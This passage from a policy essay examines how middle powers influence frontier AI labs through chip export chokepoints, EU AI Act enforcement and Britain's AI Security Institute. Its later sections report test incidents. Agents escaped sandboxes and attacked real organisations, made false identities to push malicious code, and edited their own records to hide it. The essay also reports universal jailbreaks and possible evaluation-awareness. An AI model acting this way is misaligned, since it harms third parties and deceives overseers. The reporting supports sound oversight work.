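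Members of Congress now want to put this pressure into law. They introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the foreign affairs committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) works in steps:

1. American agencies ask allied countries that make chipmaking equipment to adopt matching controls on China.
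2. After 150 days, the agencies must either certify that all of these countries have complied or give Congress a list of those that have not.
3. They must then apply American controls to equipment from the listed countries. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps.
4. They may lift those controls once the ally adopts its own.

The draft Act would cover every DUV immersion machine, regardless of its overlay, which would remove the distinctions the Dutch negotiated in 2023. It would also stop servicing at the Chinese factories it covers, including software updates and remote repairs. The United States could claim jurisdiction based on any controlled American content, or on a single chip presumed to be made with American technology. The Act would expire after five years.

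The deadline matters because Biden's officials had chosen to hold back, and the bill would take that choice away from their successors, much as in Schelling's tariff example. A European official quoted in 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, said the White House had answered EU objections by calling the bill an initiative of Congress.

ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026. 葉 reports a JPMorgan estimate that the restrictions would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same rules. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Chinese prototype gives it some support.

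Dutch politicians have objected to the US bill loudly but by conventional means. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Members of parliament wrote to American lawmakers, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten criticised the bill beside President Macron in Paris. None of them publicly threatened to withhold machines in these protests. In June, while lobbying against the bill, Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

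Sponsors have attached the proposal to the annual defence bill. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) described it as almost certain to pass as long as it stays attached, with a vote expected in mid-December. Since then, Senator Ruben Gallego has said that the proposal is too broad and may slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If Congress narrows it, Dutch lobbying may be part of the reason. But Gallego still expects enough support to keep restricting China's access to chip technology.

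### Two disputes in which China held the chokepoint

The United States has given way to a country that controlled a chokepoint, but that country was China. In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing them. China refined about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and the magnets are used in cars, aircraft and weapons. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of the magnets.

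The two governments agreed a truce that month, and American tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 145% to 30%. The tariffs were also hurting American importers, so rare earths can't fully explain the cut. The next concessions were closer to a direct exchange. After further talks in June, Washington lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the agreement over magnets also covered renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chips.

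In October, China announced much wider controls, which covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. They closely resembled America's own extraterritorial rules. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, but at the end of the month he and Xi Jinping reached a deal. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States cut a tariff and suspended, also for a year, a rule that extended its export restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

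In autumn 2025, the Netherlands was on the receiving end of China's control over part of the chip supply chain. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap components that go into most cars. On 30 September, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block or reverse the company's decisions, out of concern that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Honda cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. China began to grant exemptions after the Trump–Xi deal, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

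Judged by the three conditions, the cases compare roughly as follows.

| Chokepoint | No easy substitute? | Other side loses more? | Holder can survive retaliation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines, 2022–2024 | Yes, for many years | Doubtful, since a stoppage would also ruin ASML | No | Some time to sell, then controls close to American wishes |
| China's rare earths, 2025 | Yes, for several years | Probably | Yes, at a cost | Lower tariffs and looser American export controls |
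| Nexperia's Chinese plants, 2025 | Yes, for some months | Yes | Yes | The Dutch suspended their order |

China's size explains much of the difference, because it let China bear American tariffs for months while negotiating. Price may matter too. Rare earths and Nexperia's chips earn their sellers little compared with the value of the cars that need them, so China could stop exports without losing much money. Europe would lose more by withholding ASML's machines, the main product of its most valuable company. A middle power looking for leverage might do better with a cheap, essential input than with a famous product like those machines.

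### Taiwan, Japan and South Korea

Japan's photoresist fits that description best. It costs little compared with the chips it helps to make, and because it spoils in storage, factories can't build up large reserves. An EUV machine, by contrast, keeps working for years after delivery. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for exports to that country of photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals. South Korean firms found other sources and invested in domestic production, and Japan eased the controls in 2023 as relations improved. If Japan tried to use this leverage against the United States, it would have the further problem of relying on American forces for its defence.

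Taiwan's position is weaker than it first looks, even though no other manufacturer could replace TSMC for Nvidia at a similar scale. Taiwan depends on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese attack, and it could hardly survive losing them over a dispute about AI. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will gradually make the company less tied to the island.

South Korea has the weakest control over its step in the supply chain. Two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, lead in high-bandwidth memory, but the American firm Micron also makes it. A stoppage would still hurt, because Micron couldn't quickly replace all the lost supply. South Korea, too, relies on American troops, and its memory factories use American tools that fall within reach of the foreign direct product rule.

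### What these states asked for

These disputes concerned tariffs, export licences and the ownership of companies. No government publicly used its chokepoint in them to demand that a frontier lab test a model, add a safeguard or delay a release. The agreement over the H20 chips, which involved AI most directly, increased the supply of compute.

Most advocates of chokepoints don't propose using them to demand safety measures either. Leicht advises middle powers to build up sectors that AI depends on, from lithography to industrial production, and to bargain with them for model access, compute and military protection. A superpower could grant all of these without changing how its labs work. Leicht also urges middle powers to negotiate early, since the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

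A safety demand backed by control over ASML would be much harder to carry through. Stopping deliveries of the company's EUV machines, about 70 a year, would slow the growth of computing power but leave existing factories running. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would have a faster effect, because the machines need constant expert care. Either way, TSMC and other chipmakers would suffer first, and the shortage would later reach careful and careless labs alike. American labs would also lose more than Chinese ones, because chipmakers in China already have to work without EUV machines. Washington would therefore probably treat the demand as help for China.

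The Netherlands might do better with a smaller request. It could offer closer cooperation on exports in return for early results from tests for dangerous capabilities. The United States would give up little by sharing them, and they would help Dutch agencies prepare. There is no public sign that the Netherlands has tried this. In 2026 it has instead used its access in Washington to defend ASML's sales to China, the issue on which American lawmakers are least willing to compromise.

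## Can market rules change how frontier models are built?

A country with no chip industry can still make frontier labs meet conditions before selling to its customers. The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026, its officials have had the power to inspect general-purpose models, fine their makers and order a recall. It's less clear whether such conditions change the model everyone else uses, or only the version and paperwork that Europeans get.

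### How one market's rules spread

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named a pattern in European regulation the "Brussels effect". Regulators set a condition for selling in a large market, and firms apply it everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. No foreign government has to agree. For example, Apple put the USB-C socket required by the EU on its 2023 iPhones in every country. But when another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, the company at first allowed them only in the EU, because it can vary software settings by country at little cost.

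A firm that obeys a market's rule can meet it everywhere, make a separate version for that market, or leave. It will usually pick the cheapest option. The following costs are invented and assume a lab that earns a profit of 1,000 worldwide. The EU produces roughly a sixth of world output, and Australia about a tenth as much as the EU. If the lab's profits are proportional to output, leaving the EU would cost it about 170 and leaving Australia about 17.

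| Demand (invented costs) | Cost of meeting it everywhere | Cost of a separate version | Lab's choice in the EU | Lab's choice in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply extra documents | 3 | 1 | Separate version | Separate version |
| Filter certain outputs | 10 | 4 | Separate version | Separate version |
| Train a safeguard into the model | 20 | 60 | Meet it everywhere | Leave |
| Hold back a capability that customers value | 300 | 90 | Separate version, perhaps an older model | Leave |

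Only the safeguard trained into the model spreads beyond the EU, and only when the EU asks for it. A bigger market wouldn't make the documents or the filter spread, because market size only increases what a lab loses by leaving. A lab that is short of chips loses less by leaving, since it can sell the same computing capacity to customers elsewhere.

### Can a lab sell two versions of one model?

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over which of these cases AI resembles. Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to satisfy locally than the EU's data-protection law was. That law made firms rebuild how they stored data and obtained consent, which left them no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, firms can keep the same trained model and vary the risk assessments and disclosures by market. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually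 require changes to the model itself, but thinks the EU would have to specify them early. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice already apply to the model throughout, so customising it for each market would cost too much and the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the labs that sign it.

Each is probably right about some safeguards. A lab can put a filter in front of a model and switch it on country by country. Giving only Europeans a model that never learned some dangerous chemistry is much harder, because the lab would have to remove the material before training and then train twice. Teaching a finished model to refuse certain requests costs far less than a full training run, but the lab would have to test and maintain both variants.

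What a lab learns from testing can also spread to other markets without any change to the product. If a lab finds a serious danger while preparing a report for EU regulators, it knows about that danger when it sells the model in Texas, and it could face lawsuits if it does nothing. This may be the most dependable way for European rules to affect models elsewhere, though the lab can still decide that the danger is acceptable.

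### What the EU asks of the largest models

The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

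The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a lab can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, a lab writes down which risks it will accept, tests the model against them, reports to the EU's AI Office and commits not to proceed if the risk is too high. Schwab and colleagues note that it is one of only two documents in their sample that call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a user could already do. But the labs largely set their own limits, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published similar frameworks before the Code. It is therefore hard to credit the Code with changing much about how they build models.

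Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In summer 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese lab appeared on the first list. A lab that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it complies.

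The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The duties on general-purpose models kept their timetable, applying from August 2025 and becoming enforceable by the Commission a year later. This weakens the common argument that delays show the Act is failing against frontier labs. A less noticed amendment does affect the labs. Schwab and colleagues report that it removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so the EU can no longer impose the Code on companies that refused it.

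### Four months of enforcement

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

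So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the makers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

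The first hard cases came from accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post, 高 reports. Both labs voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but Constantin reports that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. By November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been and how the labs had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The answers could be the first good evidence of whether European scrutiny changes what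 labs do.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not publicly fined a frontier lab under the AI Act or ordered one to change a model.

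It may lack the authority to do so in these cases. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but lawyers doubt it. If the lawyers are right, this seriously limits the whole approach, because a market rule applies when a company sells something, but a lab may create a dangerous model and use it internally long before any European can buy it.

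Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, with just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit has a technical background. The unit has enough people to read reports and question a few labs, but probably too few to check in detail what each lab does during training. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what labs report about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports.

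### American pressure on the enforcer

A lab can also ignore a rule and risk the fine. If the chance of a 3% fine is one in twenty, the expected cost is only 0.15% of turnover, so the rule's effect depends heavily on whether labs expect the Commission to enforce it. The United States has tried to deter enforcement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chips against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American technology firms. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September, he threatened a trade investigation. In December, after a €120 million fine on X, the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that might face restrictions in return.

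These disputes concerned other digital laws, but officials deciding on AI fines also have to think about tariffs. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, expects frontier labs to enlist the American government to get around any requirement that becomes too annoying. Leicht also thinks that foreign rules work best while few politicians are paying attention, as with data protection, and that AI is now far too prominent for that.

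The record fits this prediction only loosely. The Commission fined Google and X and began enforcing the AI Act on the planned date. The delay to the high-risk rules is poor evidence of American influence, because dozens of European companies, including Mistral and ASML, had asked for a pause in 2025. But the Commission has not yet ordered anything that would cost a frontier lab much, so Leicht's prediction hasn't been properly tested. The threats may already be affecting what the Commission proposes. A New York Times investigation, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate further, given the economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

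### What California already obtains

Even if the labs comply fully, some of the benefit might have come without Europe's rules. Most American frontier labs are based in California, where Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
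|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Signatories write one and send it to the AI Office | Developers must publish one and follow it |
| Testing for severe risks | The Act requires it | Developers must explain how they assess such risks |
| Models used only inside the lab | Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies | The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay"; the Code adds deadlines | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
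| Power to inspect or recall a model | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Leicht doubts that Europe's gain in transparency over SB 53 was worth the effort. That seems about right for published information, and California's law is clearer about models that are never released. But EU officials can also demand access to a model and order its maker to fix it, whereas California mostly holds companies to what they have written themselves. These powers are worth little until the Commission uses them, but they would matter much more if Congress overrode the states' AI laws.

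### Whether other governments have followed

Firms can spread a rule by applying it abroad, and governments can spread it by copying it. The best evidence on copying is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. Five researchers read the original laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. If a full search found no such provision, they recorded it as absent. An outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

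The study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Overall, 22% are binding, but only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are, and two of those six apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The Korean provision seems to contradict the study's main finding that no such duty exists outside the EU. The likely explanation is that under Article 30, companies need only make an effort to have high-impact AI checked beforehand. South Korea does have binding duties to assess and manage risk, but its largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to matter to a frontier lab.

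Other governments have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk uses much more readily than its rules for general-purpose models. Chile's bill closely follows the AI Act, but two Chilean experts told the researchers that they didn't expect it to advance in its present form. Switzerland has hardly legislated, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the reach of EU law. This approach makes sense if the labs apply European safeguards everywhere, and it spares Switzerland the work of making its own rules.

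The study has two weaknesses as evidence about frontier labs. It records what the texts require but does not check what companies then do. It also takes many of its categories from EU law, as its authors acknowledge, so the EU was likely to look the most complete.

### Products that regulators did change

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including some children. Grok often did it, and posted the results publicly. Several governments responded within days, and xAI and X changed the product in stages:

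- On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. This changed who could use them.
- On 10 and 11 January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, which changed only its local availability.
- On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users. This was a new safeguard, and it applied worldwide.
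- In the same announcement, X said it would block users from generating such images of real people in countries where they are illegal. This was a safeguard for some countries only.

xAI announced no retraining of the underlying model. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot a few weeks later still got sexualised images in most of their attempts, even after warning it that the people shown had not consented.

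The worldwide safeguard looks like a small Brussels effect, but Europe was not the only source of pressure. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its records. California's attorney general announced an investigation only hours before X's statement. Advertisers and ordinary users were angry too. The demand was also unusually easy to accept, since few paying customers would leave because Grok refused to generate undressed images of strangers. The EU later wrote a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent into the Digital Omnibus, with effect from 2 December 2026. A company can comply by blocking the function in Europe.

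An earlier case involved a much smaller market. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with the same model, adding an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. It also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, which affected what data future models would learn from. The Italian order may have hastened that setting.

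Regulators have also obtained access to models without any change to the product. In 2026 the Commission pressed Anthropic to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had offered access to its own model, and that the Commission said it would use powers taking effect in August to get access to Mythos if necessary. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency before those powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. The threat of a legal order may have helped, but agreeing also required little of Anthropic, and a competitor had already offered access.

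### How large a market, and for which demands

A country doesn't need a market as large as the EU's to demand information or a local filter. Italy got its age check with about 2% of world output, and almost any country that a lab wants to serve could ask for something similar. But a filter that works only in Italy doesn't protect people elsewhere, so in practice such rules are closer to adaptation than to steering.

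A government can get a safeguard built into a model only if its market is worth more to the lab than the safeguard costs across all the lab's sales, and if a separate version for that market would cost more than the safeguard. If the safeguard cost 2% of worldwide profit, the EU could comfortably insist on it. Japan and Britain, each with 3% to 4% of world output, might just manage to. Australia and South Korea could not do so alone, but they could copy the EU's requirement word for word, which would cost the labs almost nothing extra and give them another reason to keep the safeguard. These thresholds assume that the lab's home government stays out of the dispute. If Washington responds with tariffs on cars, the government requiring the safeguard also has to weigh it against exports to America.

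No market looks large enough to make a lab stop or slow its training. If the EU tried, the lab could sell Europeans an older model, keep the new one for customers elsewhere or for its own research, and rely on its government to object. EU law also doesn't regulate most of what happens before a model is sold, so even a Commission willing to use all its powers would have little basis for ordering a lab to stop or slow training.

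## What influence does a national AI safety institute bring?

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and about ten other governments have set up something similar. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the British institute can't give labs orders, so its influence on them depends on what it finds and on whether they want its help.

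### What the British institute has to work with

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has a budget of £66 million a year, or about £1 per resident. It also has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing resources.

Labs voluntarily give the institute models before release. Unlike an ordinary customer, it can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests and see what the model could do without them. According to Schwab and colleagues' reading of its published approach, the institute measures capabilities, tests whether safeguards withstand attack, and carries out human uplift testing, which the EU's Code of Practice also calls for.

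In a typical hacking test, staff give an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long, multi-step tasks by itself) access to a simulated computer network and assign it a goal, such as finding a protected file.

The institute publishes research, general trends, and Inspect, its free software for running tests. It usually shares the details of a flaw only with the lab, because publishing them would help attackers. This makes the institute's influence hard to judge from outside.

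### What labs changed, and what the institute only measured

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, citing its parent department's annual report. That count doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities the labs fixed, or whether the labs would have found them without the institute.

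The clearest public examples of this influence come from the labs' own accounts. In September 2025, OpenAI said that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. It responded by making engineering fixes and training its filters further. The same month, Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

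These are real examples of steering, and they reached users everywhere, which few of Europe's market rules have done. But both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative. Britain also shares the credit with the American government's testing centre, which worked on the same products.

Other findings only measure how well safeguards work. In December 2025, the institute reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. It had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The labs were clearly improving, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from British testing and how much from the labs' own work.

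No lab appears to have said publicly that it delayed a release because of the institute's findings. All the known changes were to safeguards around a model, and such changes take fairly little effort.

### Nineteen actions outside the test

The AI Security Institute's best-known discovery began with a failure of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's *Incident Report* describes what they found.

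The team had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the labs' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

That leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The rate is hard to interpret because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

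In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm.

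The institute accepted part of the blame. A faulty prompt had led some agents to treat the task as impossible within the rules, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. But some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring.

This knowledge was valuable, but it doesn't yet show influence over a lab. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If it was awareness, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, and a good result in any similar test would be less reassuring.

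The incident also shows that testing carries risks as well as salary costs. A government test endangered people who had not agreed to take part, and a small institute with weaker security might not have noticed.

### A door that Washington can close

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to the British institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The exclusion at first looked like the company's own choice, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described Anthropic as declining to submit the model.

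Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official began explaining the policy with "Because they're American companies" and said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

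The White House then reversed its request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first press reports of the request and of its reversal. Anthropic had already left the institute out by 9 September, so its interruption probably lasted at least a month.

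Neither side has publicly explained the reversal. Britain may have persuaded the White House, or American agencies may have finished their review. There is no public sign that Britain made any threats, and it had little leverage to back them up. The institute had enjoyed good relations with the labs for three years, but the labs still gave priority to a request from their own government.

A British law requiring labs to share models wouldn't fully solve this. It could bind a company that sells in Britain, but a lab given conflicting orders by the British and US governments would probably obey the US and delay its British release.

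### Other institutes and their network

Most other institutes are much smaller than Britain's and do less testing of unreleased models.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Announced resources | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Science department | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Tests before release, research, testing software |
| Canada | Government, with outside research programmes | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Research grants and government projects |
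| Japan | Public information-technology agency | A few dozen staff | Guides to testing, advice to ministries |
| Singapore | University research centre | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022 | Testing methods, tests in several languages |
| South Korea | State electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Risk research and evaluation |

The original budget for Canada's AI safety institute comes to about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's, though Canada's 2026 strategy promises to expand it. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research and another does work directed by the government. The second had recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models, so Canada is only now building the capacity that Britain started with.

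There is no well-documented case of a frontier lab changing a safeguard solely because of tests by any of these four institutes. Confidentiality may be part of the reason, but the institutes' size and later start are enough to explain it.

Of the eleven jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. If Britain's institute finds a model dangerous, even ministers can't make the lab change it on those grounds.

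An international network has linked the institutes since 2024. It began with ten members, including the United States, the EU and Kenya, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members mostly pay for their own work. Their main joint product is a series of shared tests, meant to show whether different institutes get the same results when they test the same model. In one 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.

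That result is useful to the labs, and a purely American testing programme might have neglected it. But the network can't require a lab to fix anything. Its influence depends on common methods, which gives Britain an advantage because several national institutes and independent testers already use its Inspect software. A lab will find similar results from five governments harder to dismiss, especially if all five used the same software.

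### Is testing the cheapest way to steer?

The case for an institute follows from the earlier advice that a weaker state should ask for things the other side can grant without giving up much. A lab that shares a model gets free testing from skilled attackers, some of whom know things about weapons and espionage that a company doesn't. It also learns about flaws before criminals do, and can tell customers that outsiders have checked the product. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, lists independent evaluation and neutral verification of agreements among the roles still open to middle powers.

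Such a programme doesn't have to achieve much to pay for itself. If, for illustration, a serious AI-enabled attack would cost Britain £50 billion, the institute would cover its £66 million budget by cutting the yearly chance of that attack by about 0.13 percentage points. Labs are likely to accept the institute's requests, and the risk of retaliation is low, but each request has only a small effect because labs accept the ones that are easy for them to meet.

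The main weakness of the argument is that the evidence so far covers only findings that are easy for labs to act on. If testers find a jailbreak, the lab can fix it in days. If they find that a model needs six more months of work to be safe, the lab could lose customers to a competitor, and the institute has nothing to offer in return. Labs' goodwill over easy fixes is not good evidence that they would accept such a delay.

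Testers who depend on labs for access could also be too reluctant to criticize them. The institute's publication of an embarrassing account of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in July is evidence against this, but labs can still limit what outsiders reveal. In a parliamentary exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

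The value of one more tester will probably fall too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. If one of those groups would have found the same flaw a week later, British testing adds a week of safety.

Even after these deductions, testing looks like a better way to steer AI than anything chip suppliers or market regulators have tried. It has led to specific changes in leading products for a modest sum, and the September interruption reflected American priorities, not a punishment for British testing. But testing only makes small improvements to models that labs have already decided to build.

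### The same skills at home

The institute's work would be worth funding even if no lab acted on it. Its staff can tell a government what current models can do and how soon other models will match them. For example, the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A hospital system that learns of a new hacking ability in a closed model can therefore expect anyone with enough hardware to have it within about six months, and can plan its security fixes around that.

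This work needs much less cooperation from labs. Testers can use a released model as any customer would, and they can run open-weight models on their own machines. The institute has also assessed Chinese models, including Kimi K3 in a joint test with its American counterpart. If Washington cut off access again, Britain would lose early warning and the ability to test models without filters, but it would keep most of its expertise.

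Governments also need testers when they buy AI. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers to pass checks before a system is used and again after a major model update, according to Schwab and colleagues. New South Wales requires its agencies to consider whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. Someone has to be able to judge suppliers' answers to these questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute help set the standard for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet it. They warn against spreading the institute's technical staff too thinly, and the new work would need a wider mandate.

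The July incident gave staff unplanned practice in another skill that is useful at home. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and later worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. A ministry would need people who could do the same if its own AI agent misbehaved.

The institute's most visible influence has been on its own government. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed how uncertain this was. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also saw no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the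 next day and proposed four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, including independent checks on developers. He also created a cabinet committee on AI and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

These decisions concern adaptation as well as diplomacy, and they followed within a day of the letter. The institute wasn't the only cause, since Burnham had also been talking to the heads of labs and dealing with an attack on the pensions ministry. Still, a prime minister who can ask government scientists about these risks depends less on what companies choose to say.

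### Found an institute or share one?

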